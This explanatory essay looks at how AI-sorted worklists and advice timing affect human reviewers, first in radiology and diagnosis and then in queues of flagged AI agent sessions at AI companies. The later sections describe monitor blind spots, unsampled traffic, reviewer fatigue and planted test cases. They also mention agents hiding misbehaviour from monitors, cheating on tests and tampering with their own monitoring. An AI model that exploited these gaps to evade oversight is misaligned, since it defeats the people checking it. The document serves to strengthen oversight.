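*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger gains at a hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they read the same X-rays in an order set by an AI, which also helped write the reports. The median time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 563 minutes to 19 for critical cases, and from 672 to 64 for normal ones.

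Sorting alone cannot explain this, because it cannot shorten everybody's wait. The report-writing tool helped, cutting the median time per report from 2 minutes to about 30 seconds, but it can't explain the whole gain either. If the radiologists shared the X-rays equally, each had about 132. At two minutes each, that is less than four and a half hours of reading, yet the median report in the first session took more than 11 hours to appear. The radiologists were probably taking breaks, doing other work or waiting for new X-rays to arrive. The second session used a saved set of X-rays that the same people had already read.

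The effect of sorting is clearer within the second session, where critical cases took a median of 19 minutes and normal cases took 64. In the first session, the times did not differ significantly by urgency. However, only 28 cases were critical. The urgency levels also seem to be the AI's own, so a collapsed lung it missed would count as a normal case with an acceptable wait. The study therefore can't show what happened to urgent cases that the AI ranked too low.

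Reducing reporting time may not help patients. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested AI prioritisation in a randomised trial of patients whose family doctors had sent them for a chest X-ray. The trial included 93,326 X-rays from five English hospital groups (UHB, *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*). The median time to a report fell from 47 to 34 hours (UCLH BRC, *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*), but patients did not get a cancer diagnosis any sooner.

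ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026) gives the median time to a CT scan, a more detailed type of X-ray, as 53 days in both groups. Saving 13 hours shortens that by only about 1%, and a patient can easily lose those hours waiting for an appointment. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to prioritise X-rays in this setting. A collapsed lung is different, because a doctor can act on the report immediately.

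### Limiting the longest wait

Where sorting makes sense, a limit on waiting time can protect patients whom the AI ranks too low. In a simulation by Baltruschat and colleagues, any X-ray that had waited too long moved to the front of the list. This reduced the longest wait for a collapsed lung from 1,178 to 979 minutes and added only about three minutes to the average wait.

The cap on waiting time has to be short enough to help a patient whose emergency the AI missed, but long enough to leave the AI's order mostly intact. On a busy day, many normal X-rays could reach the cap together and move ahead of a new X-ray showing a collapsed lung. If the cap were very short, nearly every X-ray would reach it, and the list would return to the order of arrival.

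A hospital could instead reserve every fifth reading for whichever X-ray has waited longest. An X-ray with 20 older ones ahead of it would then be read within about 105 readings, however low the AI had ranked it. This would also spread some of the probably normal cases among the urgent ones, so radiologists would be less likely to face a long block with almost nothing to find. Urgent cases that the AI ranks correctly would wait slightly longer. None of these studies tested such a rule. Researchers could use the Hamburg simulation to estimate its effect on waiting times, but they would need real readers to test whether it helps radiologists notice more.

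## Doctors who see the AI's answer before or after forming their own

The German radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tag before they opened a woman's images. A clinic could instead hide the AI's opinion until the radiologist has recorded their own. Researchers who worry about over-reliance on AI often recommend this, because a doctor who has already worked out an answer should more easily notice when the AI is wrong.

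A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, looking mainly for signs that support it and stopping once they find some. But a doctor who answers first can become attached to their own answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, cite several reasons why people resist changing their minds. They don't want to waste the effort they have spent, they notice evidence that fits what they already believe, and going back to a finished case is extra work. Either order can therefore favour whichever answer came first, so the better order depends partly on whether the doctor or the AI is right more often.

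### Radiologists who rarely changed their answers

Fogliato and colleagues tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. The AI gave its confidence in every finding and put a red flag next to those it rated at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this information together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then revealed the AI's output and could change their answers. The accuracy figures in the table cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

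| | AI first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| X-rays for which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's answer first agreed with it slightly more, whether it was right or wrong. Taken at face value, seeing it first raised their accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong, so this order would improve overall accuracy if the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right about 94% of the time. With so few radiologists, however, the 4-point loss could easily be due to chance.

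Comparing findings just above and just below the 60% threshold is a sharper test, because they differ little except for the flag. Radiologists who saw the AI first marked 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, a jump of 28 points. For those who answered first, the jump was 15 points. They rarely changed an answer after seeing a flag, so most of their jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is a rough estimate of how much an early flag influenced borderline decisions. It mostly influenced decisions about findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

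The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. They seem to have been too stubborn. The AI was right on about 94% of findings and these radiologists on about 90%, and they disagreed on roughly 12%. Because exactly one of them is right when they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. The radiologists may still have had good reason to ignore it, since only about half of its flags were correct.

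An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 10 to 13 other radiologists, who often disagreed with each other. The participants also knew their answers would not affect any animal, so they had less reason to reconsider.

### Making people answer first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Some participants had to answer first and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice or click a button to see it. The 199 participants, recruited online, tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals. The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

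| | No AI | AI advice shown at once | One of the three designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three designs helped people resist bad advice, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The designs barely changed the overall score, which implies they lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so the benefit may come from slowing people down rather than specifically from answering first.

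*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* gives more direct support for having physicians answer before they see the AI's advice. Physicians thought aloud as they diagnosed patients, and they did best when the advice came after their own diagnosis. Those who got the advice along with the patient's information did second best, and those with no advice did worst. Physicians who answered first studied the information more thoroughly and were better at telling good advice from bad. They also benefited more when good advice contradicted their first diagnosis, so they did not simply defend it.

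How far people move towards the AI's answer after giving their own also depends on the kind of answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made numerical estimates from tissue images, then saw the AI's estimates. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's number, and time pressure seemed to increase the AI's influence. The veterinary radiologists may also have moved, but their yes-or-no answers might not show it. Someone who thinks a finding is 20% likely and sees an AI estimate of 60% could move halfway, to 40%, and still answer "no".

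### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether answering first protects doctors when an AI stops working properly. Their 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. But in this study, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

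Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and classified the recording again. Final accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In that last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, close to chance, while those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time.

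This result goes against the usual advice because answering first should help most when the AI is wrong, and in the last block it was always wrong. The people who judged first did not start out badly either, as the accuracy of their first answers did not decline significantly across the four blocks. Every answer they changed in the last block went from right to wrong, because there were only two labels and the AI always chose the wrong one. If 75% of their first answers had been correct, they would have changed nearly a third of those correct answers.

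The difference between the two groups is weaker evidence. It is about one recording in ten, and with 24 people in each group, the margin of error runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The statistically significant result is that the difference changed from block to block. The groups did about equally well over the whole experiment, so the group that judged first must have done slightly better in the earlier blocks. The trial is therefore better evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

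Other features of the trial make the last block hard to interpret. Every participant did this block last, when people who judged first had given twice as many answers and may have been more tired. The researchers also paired each sound in that block with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong. Participants may have found the mismatch confusing and relied on the AI more. A follow-up could remove the mismatch and vary the AI's reliability in a different order for each person.

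### Why give up a correct answer?

Switching to the AI's answer was reasonable if participants believed what the researchers had told them. If a doctor is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree

P(doctor is right) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

A doctor who is right 75% of the time should expect to be right in only 11% of disagreements with an AI that is 96% accurate. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the doctor is right in 75% of disagreements. To keep their correct answers, participants had to work out that the AI was no longer 96% accurate.

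Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and 18 reported one when asked directly about changes in the system. They did not find out the correct answers, and the students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* likewise adjusted their trust only when they could check the advice. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Giving their own answer first may have made this worse, because they took each disagreement with a supposedly excellent AI as another mistake they had made.

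The heart-sound AI's answers were also hard to check, because its only outputs were "normal" and "abnormal". Buçinca and colleagues' AI, by contrast, listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had already spotted the rice could see that the AI had missed it. Answering first may help mainly when people can compare their reasons with the AI's. This would fit *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, which attributes the benefit partly to physicians' engagement with the AI's reasoning.

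The veterinary radiologists may have kept their first answers so much more often because doing so took less effort. They had to go back and change a finding to follow the AI, while the heart-sound participants had to answer every question again. The radiologists were also specialists with a median of nine years' experience, while nearly half of the heart-sound participants had no professional experience. Schlicker and colleagues found no difference by experience among their 48 participants, but that sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

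The effect of timing also depends on the AI's quality. In the team experiments in *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, early advice improved predictions because teams adopted it more readily, but it made predictions worse when the algorithm was poor. The AI's quality can't explain the result in the last block of the heart-sound trial, where participants could do better only by following the AI less, and answering first did not help them do that. An experiment could test the other explanations by varying whether people answer first, whether the AI gives reasons, and what people hear about its accuracy.

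### Doctors working with a language model

When the AI is good, showing its answer first seems to do little harm. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterward. The AI alone scored 87%.

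The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points. Doctors who answered first were still willing to learn from the AI's analysis, and after seeing it they improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

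Order can also influence the AI. When doctors answered first, they pasted their answers into the conversation, and GPT-4 was still supposed to analyse the case independently. In 29 sampled cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where the AI went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a similar influence, which can make the AI's advice better or worse. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore hide the doctor's answer from the AI, and vice versa.

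In practice, advice that doctors see after forming their own opinion may come too late to change their decision. *Feasibility and impact of a computerised clinical decision support system* describes clinicians using a tool for patients with chest pain. They disagreed with its recommendations about tests in almost half of the observed cases, and each time they kept their original decision. In two-thirds of cases, they consulted the tool only after the patient had left the room.

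Patients may still prefer the doctor to go first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about imaginary consultations were wary of AI that helped with diagnosis, but not when the doctor had made an independent assessment first.

### When should a doctor see a list of diagnoses?

A list of possible diagnoses can remind a doctor of one they would have missed. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014), Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues asked 297 family doctors to diagnose nine simulated patients. Those who saw a list before asking any questions were right 69% of the time. Those who saw one after giving a first diagnosis were right 65% of the time, and those with no list 63%. Only the early list was significantly better than no list. But the early list always contained the correct diagnosis, so the experiment did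 not test whether one without it would mislead doctors.

Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, tested when to use Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses. Participants' final lists included the correct diagnosis 30% of the time when they used Isabel late and 25% of the time when they used it early. However, early users knew only the patient's age, sex and main complaint when they consulted it, while late users had the full case. The difference may therefore come from how much participants could tell Isabel rather than from anchoring on its suggestions. All 190 participants also wrote their own list before consulting it.

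A list of possible diagnoses can mislead doctors when it omits the correct one, but the evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, 89% of participants' own lists included the correct diagnosis when they had seen a checklist that contained it. The figure was 66% when the checklist omitted it, close to the 69% for participants who had no checklist and were only asked to list alternatives.

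Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, found signs of more influence. They gave 22 doctors two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses. When doctors had an AI's list of its top ten diagnoses, about 70% of the diagnoses they wrote were on that list, compared with 55% for doctors who had not seen it. The gap was similar when the list lacked the correct diagnosis. It was larger for doctors' second and third choices than for their first, so doctors may have used the list more to fill in alternatives than to replace their leading diagnosis.

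### Does the top diagnosis get chosen more often?

If doctors favour the top of a list, a correct diagnosis in eighth place may do little good. This could matter with older tools, which ranked the correct diagnosis first in only 23% to 28% of cases but somewhere in the top ten in 44% to 78%, according to *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a 2016 review.

Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003), in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed*, studied 70 trainee doctors who used a program called Quick Medical Reference on four difficult cases each. Whether trainees changed their diagnosis was related to whether the correct one appeared in the program's top ten. But the program's list depended on what the trainees typed in, and those who already suspected the correct diagnosis were more likely to get it near the top. Even among those who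 didn't suspect it, trainees who recognised and entered the most telling symptoms would probably get a better list and also be better at spotting the correct diagnosis on it.

*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians could see an AI's list of possible diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of consultations and its top suggestion in 60.9%, so when they used the list, they picked the top suggestion about 72% of the time. They may have done so because they trusted the ranking or because the top suggestion was usually right, just as people may click Google's first result because of trust or relevance.

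Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to rank its diagnoses by likelihood, but they did not vary the ranking to see if it affected doctors. Some scoring methods also would not detect such an effect. For example, the main measure in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is whether any of a doctor's three diagnoses is correct. If a wrong suggestion at the top of the AI's list pushed the right diagnosis from first to second place on the doctor's list, the score would stay the same.

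Kostopoulou and colleagues may already have the data to measure the effect of list position, because they put each doctor's list in random order in case doctors ignored diagnoses near the bottom. The lists averaged 17 items, and the early group made about 890 diagnoses. Comparing cases where the correct diagnosis was in the top half of the list with the rest would measure the effect to within about 6 points.

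That analysis would mainly measure attention, since the lists were not ranked by likelihood. To measure trust in a ranking, researchers could give doctors written cases with the same ten diagnoses, randomly place the correct one first, third or eighth, and tell only some of the doctors that an AI had put the most likely diagnoses at the top. If position affected those doctors' answers much more than the other doctors' answers, they would be relying on the AI's ranking and not just reading the top of the list more carefully.

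## Alerts sorted by how suspicious they look

People who review alerts usually run out of time before they reach the bottom of the list, unlike a doctor, who can read all ten diagnoses on an AI's list. Alert queues work in much the same way whether banks are checking card payments for fraud, security teams are checking logins, or AI companies are checking what their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) have been doing. Software scores each payment, login or agent session for how suspicious it looks, and the score may come from fixed rules, a trained model or both. *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* (2026), for example, proposes a design that combines rules, machine learning and human analysts. The system then sorts the cases by score, and a reviewer starts at the top, clears or escalates each case, and stops when time runs out.

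The order therefore determines which cases nobody reads. It also determines what the reviewer has just been looking at when each case comes up.

Most cases are harmless, so even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 10,000 agent sessions are bad, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 118 alerts, of which 18 are real. With a million sessions, it would raise nearly 12,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers when most actions are harmless.

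### What AI companies do with flagged sessions

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people review the same AI-monitor alerts in different orders. AI companies have described their alert queues but have published very little about how well their reviewers perform.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes how AI monitors read much of what agents do inside the company and flag about 1% of it. For one of the monitors, a second stage discards 95% of the flags. Software then summarises what remains and picks out the most worrying actions, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's monitors now flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, so a person reads about one flagged transcript in 2,000. The order in which researchers read those 50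 sessions probably matters much less than how the software chose them.

To test the second stage, Anthropic took five transcripts from an exercise in which staff had staged bad behaviour and mixed them into a day's traffic. The software forwarded four of them, but with only five cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. It also failed to forward two real incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage had flagged both, but the second stage probably dropped them because it focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour, so a queue sorted by one kind of danger can be a poor guide to other kinds.

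Some sessions never get a score. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the monitors sampled only 0.2% of some internal traffic, and the hacking incidents behind a rise in Anthropic's risk rating all happened in that traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

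These tests and figures cover only the software, and Pistillo and colleagues know of no public test of the human reviewers who come after it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, also argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, but it does not test the reviewers. People can also read a real alert and decide that it needs no action, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

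### The sessions nobody reads

If a reviewer reads the 200 highest-scoring sessions from the earlier example of 10,000 and finds 12 of the 20 bad ones, the precision, which is the share of the sessions they read that were bad, is 6%. Precision is easy to report, but it doesn't show how many bad sessions the reviewer missed. Here they missed 8, but the precision would still be 6% if they had missed 800.

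If the reviewer read a random sample of 200 of the other 9,800 sessions, they would find 200 × 8/9,800 = 0.16 bad sessions on average, with an 85% chance of finding none. Finding none wouldn't be very reassuring, since there could still be about 145 bad sessions among the 9,800. The reviewer would have to read about 3,675 sessions to expect to find three bad ones.

Searches through old records have the same weakness. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic checked chats that its usual filters had not covered. An AI model searched them for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic set aside those from deliberate safety testing, which left 62, and according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it found no evidence of concerning misuse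 in them. That result depends on the model's ability to flag real misuse.

The reviewer can do better by sampling more heavily where scores are higher. If the monitor is any good, a session that just missed the top 200 is more likely to be bad than one with a very low score. Suppose 6 of the 8 missed sessions are among the next 800 and the other 2 among the last 9,000. The table compares three ways to choose 200 sessions to read.

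| From the next 800 | From the last 9,000 | Bad sessions expected | Typical error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even sampling (about 16) | Even sampling (about 184) | 0.16 | 20 |
| 150 | 50 | 1.14 | 20 |
| 70 | 130 | 0.55 | 14 |

To estimate the total number of bad sessions, the analyst has to weight each one found by the inverse of its chance of being reviewed, as with clicks on low-ranked search results. In the second row, a bad session from the next 800 counts as 800/150 = 5.3, and one from the last 9,000 counts as 180.

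The second row is best for catching bad sessions and is expected to find seven times as many as an even sample. But it is no better for estimating the total, because finding one bad session near the bottom would add 180 to the estimate. The third row is a compromise between catching bad sessions and estimating the total. None of these samples gives a good estimate from one day's work, since the true number is 8 and the typical error is at least 14. A team would have to combine many days to get one.

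Weighting by score also depends on the score being informative. If an agent has learned to make bad behaviour look harmless to the monitor, its sessions will be near the bottom of the ranking, where this method samples least. The sample therefore has to include some of even the lowest-scoring sessions.

Anthropic has done some reading of this kind to check the AI systems that monitor training and score safety tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, and chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches or other methods that ignore the systems' scores. They did not find many important problems that the systems had missed. As with the 10,000 sessions, a check like this can rule out common failures but not rare ones.

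### When bad sessions become rare

So far the reviewer has recognised every bad session they read. Sorting may make bad sessions harder to recognise. If 10 of the 12 bad sessions are among the first 50 and the other 2 are among the next 150, the share of bad sessions falls from 20% to 1.3% during the shift.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people stopped searching in less time than it typically took to find one.

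Some of these misses are slips. In a similar search task, people who could take back their last answer caught many of their own mistakes, which came from responding too fast. A reviewer who spends several minutes on a transcript is less likely to make such a slip, but an undo button would be easy to add.

People are also more likely to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who sees agents cheat on tests every day could become good at noticing it and still miss the first agent that tampers with its own monitoring.

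Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found the same pattern with text in *Hacking the Human*. Each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails. Handling emails is more like reading alerts than searching pictures for tools is. However, people in the 1% group saw only three attacks each, while those in the 20% group saw 60, and this extra practice at recognising attacks could explain some of the difference. Players of the baggage game also had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. Comparing only the first three attacks each person received would help separate the effect of practice from that of rarity.

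If reviewers of the invented queue missed bad sessions at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured, with a smooth curve between the three points, they would miss about 12% of the bad sessions in the first 50 and 28% of those in the next 150. They would find 10.2 of the 12 on average. If they read the same 200 sessions in random order, 6% would be bad throughout, and they would miss about 19% of the bad ones and find 9.7.

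So sorting may help slightly, because most of the bad sessions come up while the reviewer still expects them. These numbers are only a guide, since reading a transcript is very different from looking for a hammer, and the bad sessions further down are probably subtler. But based on these numbers, the 8 sessions below the cut-off seem to be a bigger problem than the 2 near the end of the shift.

The reviewer's expectations matter more for the random sample from the other 9,800, where only 0.08% of sessions are bad. A reviewer who reads those sessions in a separate block could go weeks without seeing a bad one, and might miss the next one as a result. If an audit finds nothing, the monitor may be working, or the reviewer may have stopped looking carefully.

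### Stricter or more lenient?

Rarity can also make people flag more. The experiment with blue and purple dots comes from *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari and colleagues, 2018), which reports the same shift with other material. When threatening faces became rare, people began to call neutral faces threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject harmless ones. Even people who knew that the blue dots would become rare, or who were paid to stay consistent, changed their judgements. In an alert queue, an agent that retries a failed command might look harmless next to one that has stolen a password, but suspicious after a hundred dull sessions.

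Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) brought the two results together in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*. As targets became rare, people flagged less if they were told after each answer whether it was right, and more if they were not.

This makes sense if people use whatever information they have. People who get feedback and see few targets learn that "no" is nearly always right, so they need more evidence to say "yes". People who get no feedback can only compare the items with each other, so the most target-like ones start to look like targets.

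If alert reviewers escalate a harmless session, a colleague will probably tell them, but if they clear a bad one, usually nobody ever finds out. Hearing about false alarms but not misses should make them stricter about what counts as an alert. The English mammogram readers also became stricter during a session, although they could not immediately know whether a woman they had cleared had cancer. Perhaps they did not need feedback because they already knew from experience that cancer was rare.

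Nobody has tested this in people who read AI transcripts, and it could differ between teams. A fraud analyst gets quick feedback on false alarms when customers complain about blocked payments, and on some misses when customers report a theft. A reviewer at an AI company may get neither kind of feedback. A manager therefore shouldn't rely on whether the number of escalations falls or holds steady towards the end of a queue to judge whether reviewers are missing things.

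### Planting known cases

A team can measure this by planting sessions it knows are bad and counting how many its reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues recommend such tests and note that other fields already require them. US airport security projects images of weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and medical laboratories have to process samples whose results the testers already know.

A team would need about 60 planted cases in each part of the queue to tell whether reviewers catch 90% of bad sessions near the top and only 70% near the end. Planting ten cases a day, this would take 12 days. Adding harmless sessions that look suspicious would show whether reviewers had also become more willing to flag sessions.

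Planted cases may also improve detection. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but short practice periods with common targets and feedback on each answer worked. People then kept a good standard through long stretches with few targets and no feedback. Planted alerts could do something similar if reviewers find out straight away when they miss one, since they would otherwise hardly ever learn about their misses.

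The better reason to plant cases is measurement, because the direct effect on a day's work would be small. Adding ten planted cases to the last 150 sessions raises the share of bad ones from 1.3% to 7.5%. Going by the curve from the luggage experiment, the reviewer would catch about 0.2 more of the 2 real bad sessions on average. But without extra time, they would not reach the last ten real sessions, and so would miss about 0.13 bad sessions on average.

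Planted cases also cause little delay. If each session takes three minutes to read, a planted case delays everything behind it by three minutes. A ten-minute practice period at the start of a shift is worse, because it delays the most urgent alert by ten minutes unless someone else is on call.

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases, especially if an AI system wrote them all in the same style. People also behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues warn that results will probably overstate real performance. Old incidents with the details changed might be more convincing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using replayed near misses, invented failures and outputs already known to be bad.

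### Random places in the queue

Another remedy is to reserve some places in the queue for sessions with lower scores, much as search companies make small random swaps in their rankings. If every tenth place goes to a session from the 800 ranked just below the top 200, the reviewer still reads 200 sessions a day, but 20 of them come from this lower group.

The team would no longer read the 20 lowest-scoring sessions from the original 200. Those contain about 0.27 bad sessions on average, while the 20 new ones contain 0.15, so the team would find about one fewer bad session every eight or nine days. But it would expect to find three of the bad sessions below the cut-off within 20 days, without any extra reading. A few of the places should still go to the bottom 9,000.

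Spreading the low-scoring sessions through the queue also avoids a separate block in which almost nothing is bad. The reviewer reads each one just after several high-scoring sessions, when they still expect to find something. But mild misbehaviour could look harmless after something worse (a contrast effect), so it would be worth planting some cases in these places too.

Urgent alerts would hardly wait any longer. The first nine would keep their places, and the 50th would move to 55th, a delay of 15 minutes at three minutes per session. This seems the best trade-off among the remedies considered here, but the case for it rests on arithmetic, and nobody seems to have tested it with people who review alerts.

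### Hiding the score

Reviewers who see a score may rely on it too much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people read case files and made pretrial decisions about defendants. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score anchored on it. A reviewer might similarly glance at a session that scored 12 out of 100 and clear it, or keep looking for something wrong in one that scored 95.

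But hiding the suspicion score does little if the queue is still sorted by it, because the reviewer knows that the 180th session scored lower than the fifth. To hide the score properly, a team has to disguise the order as well.

Hiding everything the monitor found would also waste time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a bare score gives reviewers a bad choice between repeating the monitor's search and trusting it. It may be better to leave out the score and show the evidence, such as the command that triggered the alert, because reviewers can check a command but not a score of 87. The excerpt might still cause some anchoring by drawing attention away from other parts of the session.

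Hiding the score does not delay urgent alerts if the order stays the same and reviewers work at the same speed. But if a reviewer needs four minutes per session instead of three, the 50th alert waits about 50 minutes longer, and the reviewer gets through 150 sessions a day instead of 200. The 50 unreviewed sessions contain about 0.67 bad ones on average. To make up for the delay and the unreviewed sessions, hiding the score would have to make the reviewer noticeably better at judging the other 150.

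### Shuffling within risk bands

A team could also divide the alerts into a few bands by suspicion score and shuffle the alerts within each band. Reviewers would still read the riskiest band first, but an alert's place within its band would no longer reveal its score.

Bad sessions still become rare when the order is random within each band. If the first 50 sessions form one band and the next 150 another, the share of bad ones falls from 20% in the first band to 1.3% in the second. The main benefit is again measurement, because the random order lets the team compare how often reviewers escalate early and late in a band. The second band has only two real bad sessions a day, so the team would still need planted cases to find out whether reviewers were missing any.

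Shuffling the top band can cause serious delays. If each of 50 alerts takes three minutes to review, the most urgent one would wait 74 minutes on average and almost two and a half hours at worst, instead of being reviewed first. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A shuffled queue could have delayed the start of the review by an hour or more.

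The delay matters much less when people review sessions after the fact. Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week of the session, according to Pistillo and colleagues, so delaying one by an hour makes no practical difference. A team with both live and after-the-fact alerts could keep the live ones in strict order of urgency and shuffle the rest.

### When alerts arrive faster than people can read them

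When there is a backlog, reviewers who sort alerts by score may never read some of them. Suppose 300 new alerts arrive each day and the reviewer reads 200. New alerts with high scores keep going ahead of old ones with low scores, so about 100 a day stay at the bottom of the list unread. A sudden surge makes the problem worse. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company where people read about 50 sessions a week. Clearing the backlog at that rate would take almost two years, though people would presumably read faster in an emergency.

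Planted cases and random places also take up reading time, so a team under pressure is likely to drop them first, even though that is when it most needs to know whether its reviewers are still reading carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting how much each reviewer handles. If the alerts exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

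If software pauses each flagged agent until someone has read its session, a longer wait leads to lost work instead of further damage. The team can then shuffle alerts or plant test cases among them with less risk. But 40 of the first 50 sessions in the example are harmless, so pausing would mostly stop agents that had done nothing wrong.
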